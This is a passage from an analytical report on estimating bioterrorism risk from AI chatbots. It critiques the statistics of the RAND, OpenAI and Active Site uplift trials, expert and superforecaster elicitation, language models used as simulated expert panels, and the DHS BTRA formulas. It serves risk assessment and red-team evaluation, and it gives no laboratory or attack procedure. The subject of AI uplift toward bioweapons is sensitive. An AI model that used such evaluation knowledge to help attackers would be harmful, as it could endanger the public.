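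The researchers' own calculations also indicate that Active Site's trial was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. If chatbots raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. For a rise to about 17%, the chance would be 73%. A rough calculation suggests that a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, at least four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller increase.

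The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, that interval corresponds to a success rate with chatbots of between just under 2% and about 17%. In Righetti's main scenario, a more advanced AI system multiplies the number of science graduates who could make a virus by eleven. The trial is evidence against an effect of that size for novices using mid-2025 models, though it measured success on practice tasks over eight weeks, while Righetti was estimating the ability to make a virus. Developers have since released several newer generations of models.

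Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a single statistical model. It estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some improvement was about 85%. People with chatbots were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is suggestive evidence of a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, and the tasks are not independent, since participants decided which to attempt and some tasks required success at an earlier one.

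RAND's trial was even weaker because it compared only eight cells with four. The twelve scores in the table above imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 would be substantial on a nine-point scale where most plans scored between 2 and 5. Mouton and colleagues say they could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the change to be detected, so it would be closer to twenty times as large.

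OpenAI had 25 people in each of its four groups and stated that it could detect only very large effects. If individual scores typically varied by two points around the average (an invented figure), researchers would miss a real gain of 0.88 about half the time. OpenAI also tested many combinations of task, measure and group. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance, so they usually demand stronger evidence for each. With ten comparisons, for instance, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%.

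OpenAI says in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that measure, without correcting for multiple comparisons. A sceptic can fairly reply that the correction is meant to stop researchers from picking the most favourable comparison afterwards. But OpenAI wanted the trial to work as a tripwire, an early warning that a model is becoming dangerous. It points out that standard statistics are designed to avoid false alarms, while for this purpose a missed warning could do far more harm.

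Larger or repeated trials teach more people about biological threats, which is partly why OpenAI kept its sample small. It also used a different biological agent for each task so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Active Site could recruit more people because its tasks used harmless materials. Cost also limits the size of trials, since participants must be paid, vetted and supervised.

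### What the trials took from the red cells

RAND's study is the closest to the older exercises, because its participants played attackers and produced plans that experts judged. OpenAI kept the expert judges but replaced the open-ended plot with written questions that had right answers. In the Active Site trial, nobody had to play an attacker, and the researchers measured cells, DNA and virus in the laboratory. The trial used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous organism and tested physical skill, so it looks more like BACUS than the Analytic Red Cell, except that its participants were novices.

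Researchers added methods from medicine and the social sciences to the attack-planning exercise: a control group, random assignment, tests of statistical significance and, in two of the trials, blind scoring. The control group let them measure how much a chatbot helps. Researchers could not have measured this for any tool with the Analytic Red Cell or BACUS.

In their RAND study, Mouton and colleagues cite the US military's manual on joint planning for the form of the attack plans. For the nine-point scale, they cite a RAND and University of California manual for judging medical treatments and the National Institutes of Health's guidance on scoring grant applications. They present red teaming as a practice with a long history in cybersecurity. None of these sources is a bioterrorism assessment. RAND and DHS both used role-play and the term "red cell", but this similarity does not establish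 that RAND took them from DHS. The documented link to biosecurity is through the judges from Gryphon Scientific.

RAND's researchers combined a red cell with a controlled trial but did not resolve the conflict between the two methods. In describing their method, they argue that too much standardisation prepares defenders for a narrow set of threats and leaves them open to surprises. In their conclusions, however, they call differences in the cells' knowledge, assumptions and deadlines "unhelpful" and want to reduce them. Both positions make sense, because varied cells come up with a wider range of plots but make a chatbot's effect harder to measure. One exercise can hardly collect varied ideas and measure that effect well. An agency could run varied red cells to find worrying scenarios and then test a few of them in large, uniform trials.

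The AI trials also had nobody trying to detect the participants, unlike the older exercises. At Sandia, the black teams tried to detect the plots, and the BACUS staff checked whether outsiders could notice the plant. RAND's security experts judged whether a plan could work operationally, which may have included the risk of getting caught, but they were judging plans on paper. If a chatbot helps people work faster but leads them to place suspicious orders or leave a record of their questions, a trial that measures only their success would record the benefit but not the greater risk of getting caught.

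### A plan, a laboratory result and an attack

People often draw conclusions about attacks from evidence about plans, but a good plan, a successful experiment and an actual attack are three different outcomes. When RAND published its final results, it announced that large language models did not increase the danger of a biological attack by terrorists or other private groups. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that March, Walsh (2024) thought this might overstate the findings, because RAND had only studied people's ability to produce a plan. He made a similar criticism of OpenAI's conclusion. The report by Mouton and colleagues is more careful than the announcement. They write that their results "could not disprove the existence of risk", and they cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng's point that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one.

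Judging the threat by the quality of a written plan can understate or overstate it. Real attackers can revise a poor plan after each failure, and a better plan may be one its writers could never carry out. OpenAI found detailed instructions and troubleshooting advice for dangerous work already online, and inferred from the rarity of attacks that laboratory access and practical expertise were the more likely obstacles. If so, improving the written plan would change little. In his later paper on risk analysis, Walsh used OpenAI's accuracy scores as stand-ins for probabilities of success, though he acknowledged that developing a plan is different from carrying it out.

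Laboratory success is closer to a real attack, but Active Site's trial also left out much of what an attacker would need to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory, the materials and some ready-made components, and it simplified the work with DNA. Participants did the tasks separately, so even the nine who completed all three did not carry out one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could set up a laboratory or complete such a project without further expertise or resources. They also advise against treating the results as a worst case, since a determined user might have better tools and more skill with chatbots. Participants could study only during the sessions, while a real attacker could work for years.

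Biological attacks are too rare for any trial to reproduce. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that lists 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 attacks of all kinds over 50 years. (They give the share as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.02 percent.) These attacks killed one person for every four incidents. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, gave Transformer a narrower count of fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. She said that so few cases make it hard to know whether lack of knowledge is what stops people from using biological weapons. If something else stops them, the number of attacks might hardly change even if a perfectly designed trial showed that a chatbot gave large uplift.

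## Asking experts for probabilities

Trials cannot supply every number a risk assessment needs, so assessors ask specialists to estimate the rest, a method called expert elicitation. The procedure matters because specialists often have little practice at making numerical estimates, and a vague question or a confident colleague can easily shift their answers.

### From a question to a number

Organisers first look for experts who know different parts of the problem and work in different places, since colleagues tend to have read the same things and share assumptions.

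Then they write the questions, which have to specify the event, the place, the deadline and whatever the experts should take as given. Clear questions are hard to write. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a question about ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. The briefing gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average sum they pay ($550,000). The question was about the sum, but four out of five panellists in each of two panels started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. After the researchers reworded the question, one panel's answers came within 6% of human experts' estimates.

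Those panellists were language models, but people misread questions too. One of the modellers wrote in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently.

One way to gather the answers is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their figures, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a prominent expert. The private first round guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study usually takes three to four months.

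The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a faster variant in which experts give estimates twice. Between the two rounds they talk to one another to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, but they don't have to reach agreement.

Somebody then has to combine the answers, and for rare events the choice of formula can matter more than the choice of experts. Suppose three specialists put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.01%, 0.3% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is 3.4%, more than ten times as high. The highest estimate accounts for almost all of the mean, but raising it to 90% would leave the median unchanged.

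The last step is to check calibration. An expert is well calibrated if things he considers 10% likely happen about one time in ten. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method in which organisers include questions whose answers only they know, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. This works best when the test questions resemble the real ones. An assessor could test a microbiologist on laboratory accidents, of which there are many, but a good score would be weak evidence of how well he judges terrorists.

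### Probabilities about probabilities

For the 2006 BTRA, DHS collected a distribution, meaning a range of possible values with more weight on some than on others, for the probability at each branch of the event tree. The National Research Council committee considered this an unnecessary complication, because the expected value of each distribution alone would have given the same results.

The invented three-step attack used earlier, with chances of 20%, 10% and 50%, shows why. Suppose the specialist is unsure about the middle step, producing enough of the agent, and thinks its true chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 15%.

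| Chance of producing enough | Weight | Chance that the whole attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | One half | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5% |
| 15% | One half | 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 1.5% |
| Average of the two rows | | 1% |
| Single figure of 10% | | 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 1% |

The answers match because the middle probability is only used as a multiplier, so averaging before multiplying gives the same result as averaging afterward. They still match if the first step is also uncertain, as long as the two uncertainties are unrelated. DHS ranked agents by average deaths, so the ranges could not change the ranking. The 500 random draws mostly approximated an answer that one pass through the tree would have given exactly. Experts had to supply thousands of probabilities for each agent, so leaving out the ranges would have saved a lot of work. The committee also saw no need for alternatives to probability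 theory such as fuzzy logic, which DHS had asked about.

The argument does not hold if whatever makes the first step easy also makes the second one easy, because the uncertainties are then related and the averages no longer match. Suppose the chance of obtaining the agent is either 10% or 30%, and the 30% always occurs together with the 15%. The chance of success is then 1.25% instead of 1%.

The ranges also affect the probability that at least one of several attempts will succeed. With ten attempts at a step and a 10% chance each time, that probability is 65%. If the chance is equally likely to be 5% for all ten attempts or 15% for all ten, the probability is 60%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so the range doesn't change a ranking by average deaths.

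Ranges also show where research would help. Two specialists who both estimate 10% contribute the same number to the ranking, but if one would be astonished by 12% and the other thinks it could be 40%, only the second has identified something worth studying. DHS used the BTRA to plan laboratory work, which gave it a reason to collect ranges.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

In June 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published a survey of 85 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons. On average they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29%, and thought a biological attack about as likely or slightly more so. Lugar's report put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten.

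Ten years later, nobody had used a nuclear weapon and there had been no large biological attack. However, insurgents in Iraq had set off chlorine bombs in 2007, and sarin had killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013. Whether the 70% forecast came true therefore depends on whether chlorine bombs and a government's use of sarin count. The congressional commission's forecast that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not by the end of 2013 is ambiguous in the same way, although nothing of the kind the commission feared had happened by then.

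The nuclear forecast is easier to judge, but a decade without an attack is only weak evidence about its accuracy. A 29% chance of an attack within a decade implies a 71% chance of no attack, while a 3% chance implies a 97% chance of none. A decade without an attack therefore favours the lower forecast by odds of only about 1.4 to 1. It would take nearly a century without an attack to reach odds of 20 to 1, and by then the conditions the forecasters had described would no longer exist.

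JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, concluded in its 2009 report *Rare Events* that nobody should rely on a model until its predictions have passed a test against real events. No such test is possible if the event has never happened. JASON added that terrorism depends on human behaviour, which is harder to predict than physical systems, and it found no credible method for anticipating terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

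This objection applies to expert judgement as much as to software. One way to weaken it is to include some questions whose answers will soon be known and check how accurate the experts were on those. Researchers have now done this for AI and biological risk.

### Sixty-eight forecasters and a virology test

In 2025 Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people invited for their strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Their main question was how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then answered it again assuming that AI had reached one of 13 levels of ability, and again with safeguards in place.

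| What the specialists assumed | Median estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but developers block attempts to get around safeguards and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

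According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the superforecasters' results were similar.

The specialists saw slightly more danger in an AI system that does well on a written test than in a world where half of all non-experts can make influenza, although the second seems far worse. Perhaps they thought that a system able to beat virologists would help skilled people as well as novices. They may also have drawn little distinction between alarming scenarios and answered about 1% for each.

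The survey also asked when AI would reach these levels, and these forecasts could be checked against results. Most forecasters did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the test on OpenAI's o3, which matched the top team by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached a second level, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Forecasters who were wrong by at least five years about when AI would reach a test score may also be wrong about epidemics, though predicting the two takes different knowledge.

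*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey from the same institute by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial before anyone knew it. The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the two groups in the table.

| Share of novices completing the three main tasks | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
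|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 of them, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the ranking is based on a single trial.

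Forecasters in one survey underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a written test, while those in the other overestimated how much chatbots would help novices. So an official cannot correct expert forecasts about AI simply by raising them.

The forecasts of an epidemic are also hard to reconcile. In the first survey, the median specialist put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, months after o3 had matched them, and the second panel still put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. That panel had different members, and some may not have known about the test. Its definition was also broader, covering outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage as well. Still, anybody who wants to use the 1.5% should first explain why the second panel's estimate was so much lower after the condition had been met.

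After learning the trial's result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again: 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable if most of the risk has nothing to do with novices and chatbots, and the definition does include other sources, such as laboratory accidents. The forecasters' median rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices with chatbots succeed and only 5% of those without do.

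JASON's objection applies to these figures. At a yearly risk of either 0.3% or 1.5%, almost every year will pass without the event. The record would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after about 250 years without one.

The pool of experts was wider than the BTRA's in 2006, but the institute recruited partly from AI-biosecurity workshops and biosecurity think tanks, and people who think the danger is small seldom make a career of studying it. The superforecasters are a useful check on this bias, although they had the same public evidence as everybody else. The field is also still small, and the institute that ran both surveys helped Righetti with a forecasting survey for his own risk estimate. Agreement among the two surveys and his estimate would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

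The headline figures mostly hide how much forecasters disagree. In the second survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. People will remember the headline figure of 0.3%, though the institute also published this range.

### Turning test scores into probabilities

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has tried to connect AI models' scores on standard tests to the probability of harm. Its pilot study was about computer crime, but it also intends the method for biological weapons. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied one step of an attack on a large company, the step where a criminal group develops and installs malicious software. They told experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure that professional forecasters had produced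 for another study.

The experts then saw five tasks from Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human team took seven minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. They followed a fast version of the IDEA protocol, with seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

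On average, the experts thought that the models of early 2025 would raise the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

The old faults are easy to find here, largely because Murray and colleagues published every anonymous estimate and discussed most of the problems themselves. Of the 20 people they invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers then dropped two of the seven who had misread what was asked, leaving five.

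The design encouraged anchoring in two ways. First, all participants received the same initial figure of 25%, and on the easiest task their revised estimates all lay between 25.5% and 30%. Such small increases would be expected if the task added little, but any error in the 25% carries over into every answer. Second, the tasks came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt a pull to raise their figure each time.

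The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed widely on the fourth task, the second hardest. The three remaining members of Group A said 60%, 55% and 60%, while the two in Group B both said 33%. Group A reasoned that most criminal groups have modest skills and would gain a lot from a capable assistant. Group B replied that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The average of all five estimates is 48%, which is more than six points from any of them. It also hides the most useful finding, that the answer depends on how much a puzzle resembles a real attack.

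The discussion helped in one case and may have done harm in another. One participant lowered an estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%, apparently because the discussion corrected a misunderstanding. On the fourth task, the Group A member who ended at 55% had started at 40%, below both of his colleagues. He may have heard a good argument or given in to the majority.

The wording was also too vague. Participants asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Murray and colleagues concluded that such scenarios need much more detail, and that trials with real people would leave experts less to guess.

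### Language models as experts

Getting a full set of estimates from people takes a lot of time. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, for dozens of quantities at about five levels of AI ability. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the subject, and the researchers expect such people to be scarcer in biology than in computer security.

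SaferAI therefore also tries language models as stand-ins for experts. It wrote detailed profiles of five imaginary security specialists, one of whom leads simulated break-ins at large companies. A model answers in the character of each. It first analyses the puzzle, then sets a plausible range, checks its answer for over- or underconfidence, and gives an estimate with reasons. SaferAI averages the five estimates.

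SaferAI found that the simulated experts could tell hard puzzles from easy ones, raised their risk estimates when the attacker was more skilled, and changed their answers sensibly when the defences changed. Their estimates closely matched those of one of the two human groups, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the groups disagreed so much that an estimator had a fair chance of landing near one of them.

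Lorenz and Fritz, of the CISPA research centre in Germany, ran a more thorough check. It is not completely independent, since an M. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's companion study of computer crime, one of the studies they tried to reproduce. They first asked simulated panels to predict an AI system's scores on three security benchmarks from the scores of other systems. The best models were off by about five percentage points on average. They did much worse when the researchers hid the names of the AI systems, as expected if they were using that information. But predicting one test score from others is much easier than predicting what criminals or terrorists will do, and it is the only part of the check with a known right answer.

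For the Cybench workshop, the panel based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of Group A's estimates on average, closer than the two human groups were to each other. A panel based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was 13 points away.

Simulating an expert panel with AI models worsens the problem of a narrow pool of experts more than any other fault. After the panellists had seen a summary of one another's answers, different characters played by the same model differed by only half a percentage point on average, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.4 points. Five characters played by one model are therefore closer to one specialist who answers five times, and an assessor who wants variety should use several models instead of inventing more characters.

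The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their stated ranges contained the correct benchmark score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz advise assessors to judge uncertainty from the first round, or by comparing models, because discussion further narrows the spread of estimates.

An assessor can also rerun a simulated panel with a clearer question or new evidence, using a fresh conversation so that earlier answers do not act as an anchor. This is not possible with a human panel. But when estimates take little effort to get, assessors have one less reason to keep a model simple, as the National Academies had wanted the BTRA to be. An assessor can use simulated experts to fill in thousands of missing estimates in an afternoon without learning anything new.

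SaferAI also returns to the BTRA's use of distributions, with better reasons than DHS had. It turns each expert's range into a distribution over the probability and draws from it at random. The ranges matter because SaferAI is estimating the chance of at least one successful attack in a year. It also takes all the figures in a given draw from the same expert, which preserves disagreement that averaging would remove. For example, suppose one expert gives two steps a 10% chance each and another gives them 30% each. Multiplying each expert's figures and then averaging the results gives 5%, while averaging the experts first gives 20% for each step and a result of 4%.

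SaferAI's reference lists include neither the BTRA nor the reviews, and the similarities between the two methods do not show that SaferAI borrowed from the BTRA. SaferAI cites nuclear safety, where regulators have long used elicitation. Lorenz and Fritz mention an American study of five nuclear plants that needed several hundred experts, and DHS cited what appears to be the same study as a source for the BTRA. The methods are similar because both draw on nuclear safety.

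### The case for writing the number down

People who use elicitation argue that officials will act on somebody's judgement in any case, and that a stated judgement is better than an unstated one. They seldom claim that elicitation is accurate. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call this "rigor over impressionism". An expert who says that AI will "significantly" increase the danger can hardly ever be proved wrong, but if the expert says that losses will rise tenfold and they do not rise, others can ask which assumptions failed.

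The nuclear industry is the usual precedent. American regulators published a large probabilistic study of reactor accidents in 1975, although one adviser had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked it, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected some of its findings. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* still counts the study as a success because it set out its assumptions so that reviewers could criticise specific data and choices.

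The reviewers of the BTRA could do this only in part, because DHS had classified the assessment and documented it poorly. The AI studies are much better in this respect. Readers can see that Group B had two members, and that the forecasters expected AI to match virologists after 2030, when it did so in 2025. The forecasters' error is visible because they gave a date instead of saying that this would happen "eventually".

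The analogy is weaker on accuracy, because engineers can count how often reactor parts fail, whereas laboratory work or tests can check only some steps of a biological attack. Expert forecasts for those steps may soon be corrected, but estimates of how many people will attempt an attack are likely to remain opinions. They are still worth recording, with the reasons and the full range of answers, so that readers do not mistake a figure such as 0.3% for a measurement.

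## Multiplying the stages of an attack

Once assessors have a probability for each stage of an attack, they usually multiply the probabilities together. DHS did this in the BTRA, and several researchers have since done it for attackers who have help from AI. For an attack with n stages, the formula is:

Chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance of completing stage 1, p₂ is the chance of completing stage 2 for an attacker who has completed stage 1, and so on. Two more quantities turn this into a risk:

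Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

An assessor who compares several kinds of attack does this for each one and adds up the results, as DHS did for the BTRA's 28 agents.

The multiplication is a basic rule of probability and holds for any attack. The result can still be wrong if the analyst chooses unsuitable stages, ignores how one stage affects the next, or estimates a factor badly. If six factors are each twice as high as they should be, the result is 64 times too high. If each is randomly either double or half what it should be, the result is typically wrong by a factor of five or six.

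### Needless stages and a wrong formula

The National Academies thought several of the BTRA's 17 stages were unnecessary. Five consecutive stages covered where a group made the agent and how it processed it. The committee called them a "somewhat artificial taxonomy" and suggested merging them, along with the last two chances to intercept the attackers. It accepted that the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center might want the finer steps, because their analysts could match each one to signs of a particular capability, but nobody had briefed it on this. DHS could have kept a detailed list for investigators and still asked its experts for one probability for the group of steps.

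The order of the stages also caused trouble, because attackers in the model chose an agent only after the frequency of attack and the type of target. DHS therefore needed a probability for each of 28 agents at 32 different points, or 896 in all. According to *Review of BTRA Modeling* (Washburn, 2008), it instead asked the experts for one probability per agent, set this to zero wherever the agent was impossible, and scaled the rest to add up to 100%. Washburn, a retired professor of operations research who reviewed the model for the committee, warned that an agent's overall probability might then differ from the one the experts had given.

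Suppose the experts think attackers are equally likely to choose agent A or agent B, and equally likely to attack either of two types of target. If A works against only one type, the model gives A a 50% chance of being chosen for that type and no chance for the other, or 25% overall. That is half the experts' estimate, so the model's estimate of A's risk is also half what it should be.

The clearest mistake was in how DHS treated repeated attacks. It assumed that a group that had succeeded once would keep attacking until the authorities stopped it. If each further attack has a chance q of getting through, the expected number of attacks, including the first, is 1/(1 − q).

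| Formula for the expected number of attacks | q = 0.9 | q = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed in the 2006 assessment: 1 + q/(1 + q)² | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| Used in the calculations: 1 + q/(1 − q)² | 91 | 5.9 |
| Correct: 1/(1 − q) | 10 | 2.8 |

The printed formula is wrong, because it gives 1.25 attacks even for a group that nobody can stop. DHS (2008) replied that this was a typographical error and that its software had used the formula in the middle row, which DHS agreed was also wrong. The committee had warned of errors of about a factor of ten, but its q = 0.9 was only an illustration. In the model, q averaged 0.64 when a group produced its agent in the United States and 0.56 when it did so abroad. At those values the software overstated the number of attacks by a factor of about two, so DHS was right about the size of the error.

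DHS claimed that the error cancelled out when the analysts normalized the results, and this is nearly true. The overstatement was a factor of 2.14 for production in the United States and 1.71 for production abroad, so it cancels completely only if domestic and foreign production contributed in the same proportions to every agent's risk. At worst, the ratio between two agents' risks would be wrong by about a quarter, which is small on a chart whose scale rises in multiples of ten.

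The committee imagined a cheap, reliable alarm that, together with sheltering and quarantine, cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third. The same cancellation would leave the BTRA's normalized figures unchanged, so an official comparing the charts from before and after would see no benefit.

Correcting the formula would not have made the assumption behind it realistic. To account for tighter security after a first attack, DHS reduced the chance of getting past each of three checkpoints by a tenth, which made later attacks about 27% less likely to get through. But the committee expected any detected attack, even a failed one, to change all the probabilities in the tree, so DHS would have to redo the analysis. For the 2008 edition, DHS dropped the formula and asked intelligence analysts how many successful attacks in a row they would expect.

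Washburn also objected that multiplying one attack's toll by the number of attacks gives the right average but the wrong spread. Suppose each of two attacks is equally likely to kill nobody or 1,000 people. Doubling the toll of one attack gives an even chance of no deaths or 2,000 deaths. Adding the tolls of two separate attacks gives a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of 1,000 and a 25% chance of 2,000. DHS answered that it had multiplied the frequency of attacks and left the toll of a single attack unchanged. This avoids the wrong spread, but it means the results do not show how many people a series of attacks might kill.

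The committee also complained that the random draws for the branches at one point of the tree might not add up to 100%. DHS explained convincingly that its procedure forced them to. But it also wrote that its experts had rarely given enough information to set the width of each range, and that when they hadn't, its analysts had chosen the widest range that still had a single peak. The resulting error bars therefore depended heavily on the analysts' rule, although elsewhere in the same reply DHS defended the ranges as a record of the experts' uncertainty and called the error bars "instrumental" in sorting agents into tiers.

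### A disease model finer than its data

In the formula, harm per success is a single number, but DHS needed a set of models to estimate it. One type, SEIR, divides a population into people who are susceptible to a disease, exposed to it, infected, or recovered, and calculates how fast they move from one group to the next. DHS was developing a detailed version that included medical treatment, which the committee thought was more complex than the data could support.

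The data matter because small differences in such a model's inputs can produce very large differences in its results. If each patient infects 1.5 others, the tenth round of infections has about 58 cases for every original case. With two infections per patient, that round has 1,024 cases, about 18 times as many.

The committee's example was smallpox, according to the draft that DHS quotes. After 2001, several prominent modellers studied how well different measures would control a smallpox epidemic. They had good data from past outbreaks but disagreed for years about which would be enough. They eventually traced the disagreement mainly to assumptions about when patients become infectious and how quickly health officials respond. For an agent with less data, experts would have to guess many more such numbers.

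The committee's published chapter lists the detailed version among the plans for 2008, which supports DHS's complaint that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. In 2006, DHS had used SEIR models for only the six contagious agents. DHS also showed that parts of the draft closely matched an e-mail by Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist. Lipsitch had heard most of one briefing on the 2008 plans and wrote that he had spent only an hour on the work.

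Lipsitch's warning about complexity was good advice for the 2008 edition but a weak reason to reject the 2006 results. DHS complained that the draft did not discuss the model DHS had used for the other 22 agents. If that was true, the dispute did not settle whether the death tolls for most of the BTRA's agents were reliable.

### When threat, vulnerability and consequence are correlated

The shorthand "threat times vulnerability times consequence" is the same kind of product, with only three factors. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that it can mislead officials who use it to divide money among defences. He took examples from a DHS framework for protecting infrastructure. One of his objections is that the formula leaves out correlation. Multiplying the averages of two factors gives too low a result if they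 tend to be high together, and too high a result if one tends to be low where the other is high.

This can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, an official must choose which of two groups of buildings to protect, and every building is equally likely to be attacked.

| | Chance that an attack succeeds | Deaths if it does | Expected deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, small building | 20% | 100 | 20 |
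| Group A, large building | 80% | 900 | 720 |
| **Group A, average** | 50% | 500 | 370 |
| Group B, small building | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Group B, large building | 20% | 1,100 | 220 |
| **Group B, average** | 50% | 600 | 150 |

The correct figures are 370 expected deaths per attack for group A and 150 for group B, because A's large building is badly guarded and B's is well guarded. If the official multiplies the averages, the results are 250 for A and 300 for B, which makes B look worse. The official could avoid the error by calculating each building's risk before averaging.

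Cox's objection applies more to the shorthand than to the BTRA, because an event tree can make each probability depend on earlier stages. The wording that the National Academies accepted in 2010, in which risk is "a function of" the three terms, also allows those terms to be correlated.

### Test scores as probabilities

Walsh multiplied probabilities to show how an assessor might compare an attack with and without a chatbot. He divided an attack into five steps: having the idea, acquiring the material, producing it, making it into a weapon, and delivering it. He used accuracy scores from OpenAI's 2024 trial, in which specialists had marked written answers on a ten-point scale, as the probability of each step. A computer drew a score for each step, multiplied the five, and repeated this 10,000 times. Walsh assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, a hypothetical figure.

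| | Average chance of success | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 0.005 | 500 |
| Internet and chatbot | 0.017 | 1,700 |

On these figures, access to a chatbot adds 1,200 deaths per attempt. Walsh did not estimate how often anybody would try, so the figures do not give a yearly toll.

The weak point is treating scores as probabilities. A score measures the quality of a written answer, not the share of attempts that succeed. Instructions with nine correct steps and one critical mistake might score 9 out of 10 and fail every time. Treating scores as probabilities would be wrong even if planning were all that mattered in an attack.

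Multiplying five steps makes the problem much worse. Walsh's two results work out to an average chance of success of about 35% per step without the chatbot and 44% with it, a gap of about one point on OpenAI's scale. Over five steps, this gap becomes a 3.4-fold increase in risk.

If instead an answer worth 3.5 points gave a 5% chance of completing a step, and one worth 4.4 points gave an 8% chance, the same scores would imply about 0.03 expected deaths per attempt without the chatbot and 0.33 with it. The risk would be thousands of times lower than in Walsh's figures, but the chatbot would increase it about tenfold instead of 3.4-fold. Nobody knows which conversion is right, so an official cannot use the scores to determine the size of the risk or of the increase.

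The differences in accuracy may also be due to chance. OpenAI found that they were not statistically significant, but Walsh's simulation turned them into more than a tripling of risk. He presented the numbers as an exercise to show how the framework works. They are useful for that purpose, but they are not evidence about chatbots.

### Righetti's six factors

In his estimate of the risk from lone attackers, Righetti multiplies six factors:

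- the number of people in a group (A)
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory (L)
- a share that allows for attackers whom the authorities catch or stop (O)
- the share who would try in a given year (R)
- the chance that an attack "takes off" into an epidemic (E)
- the deaths if it does (D)

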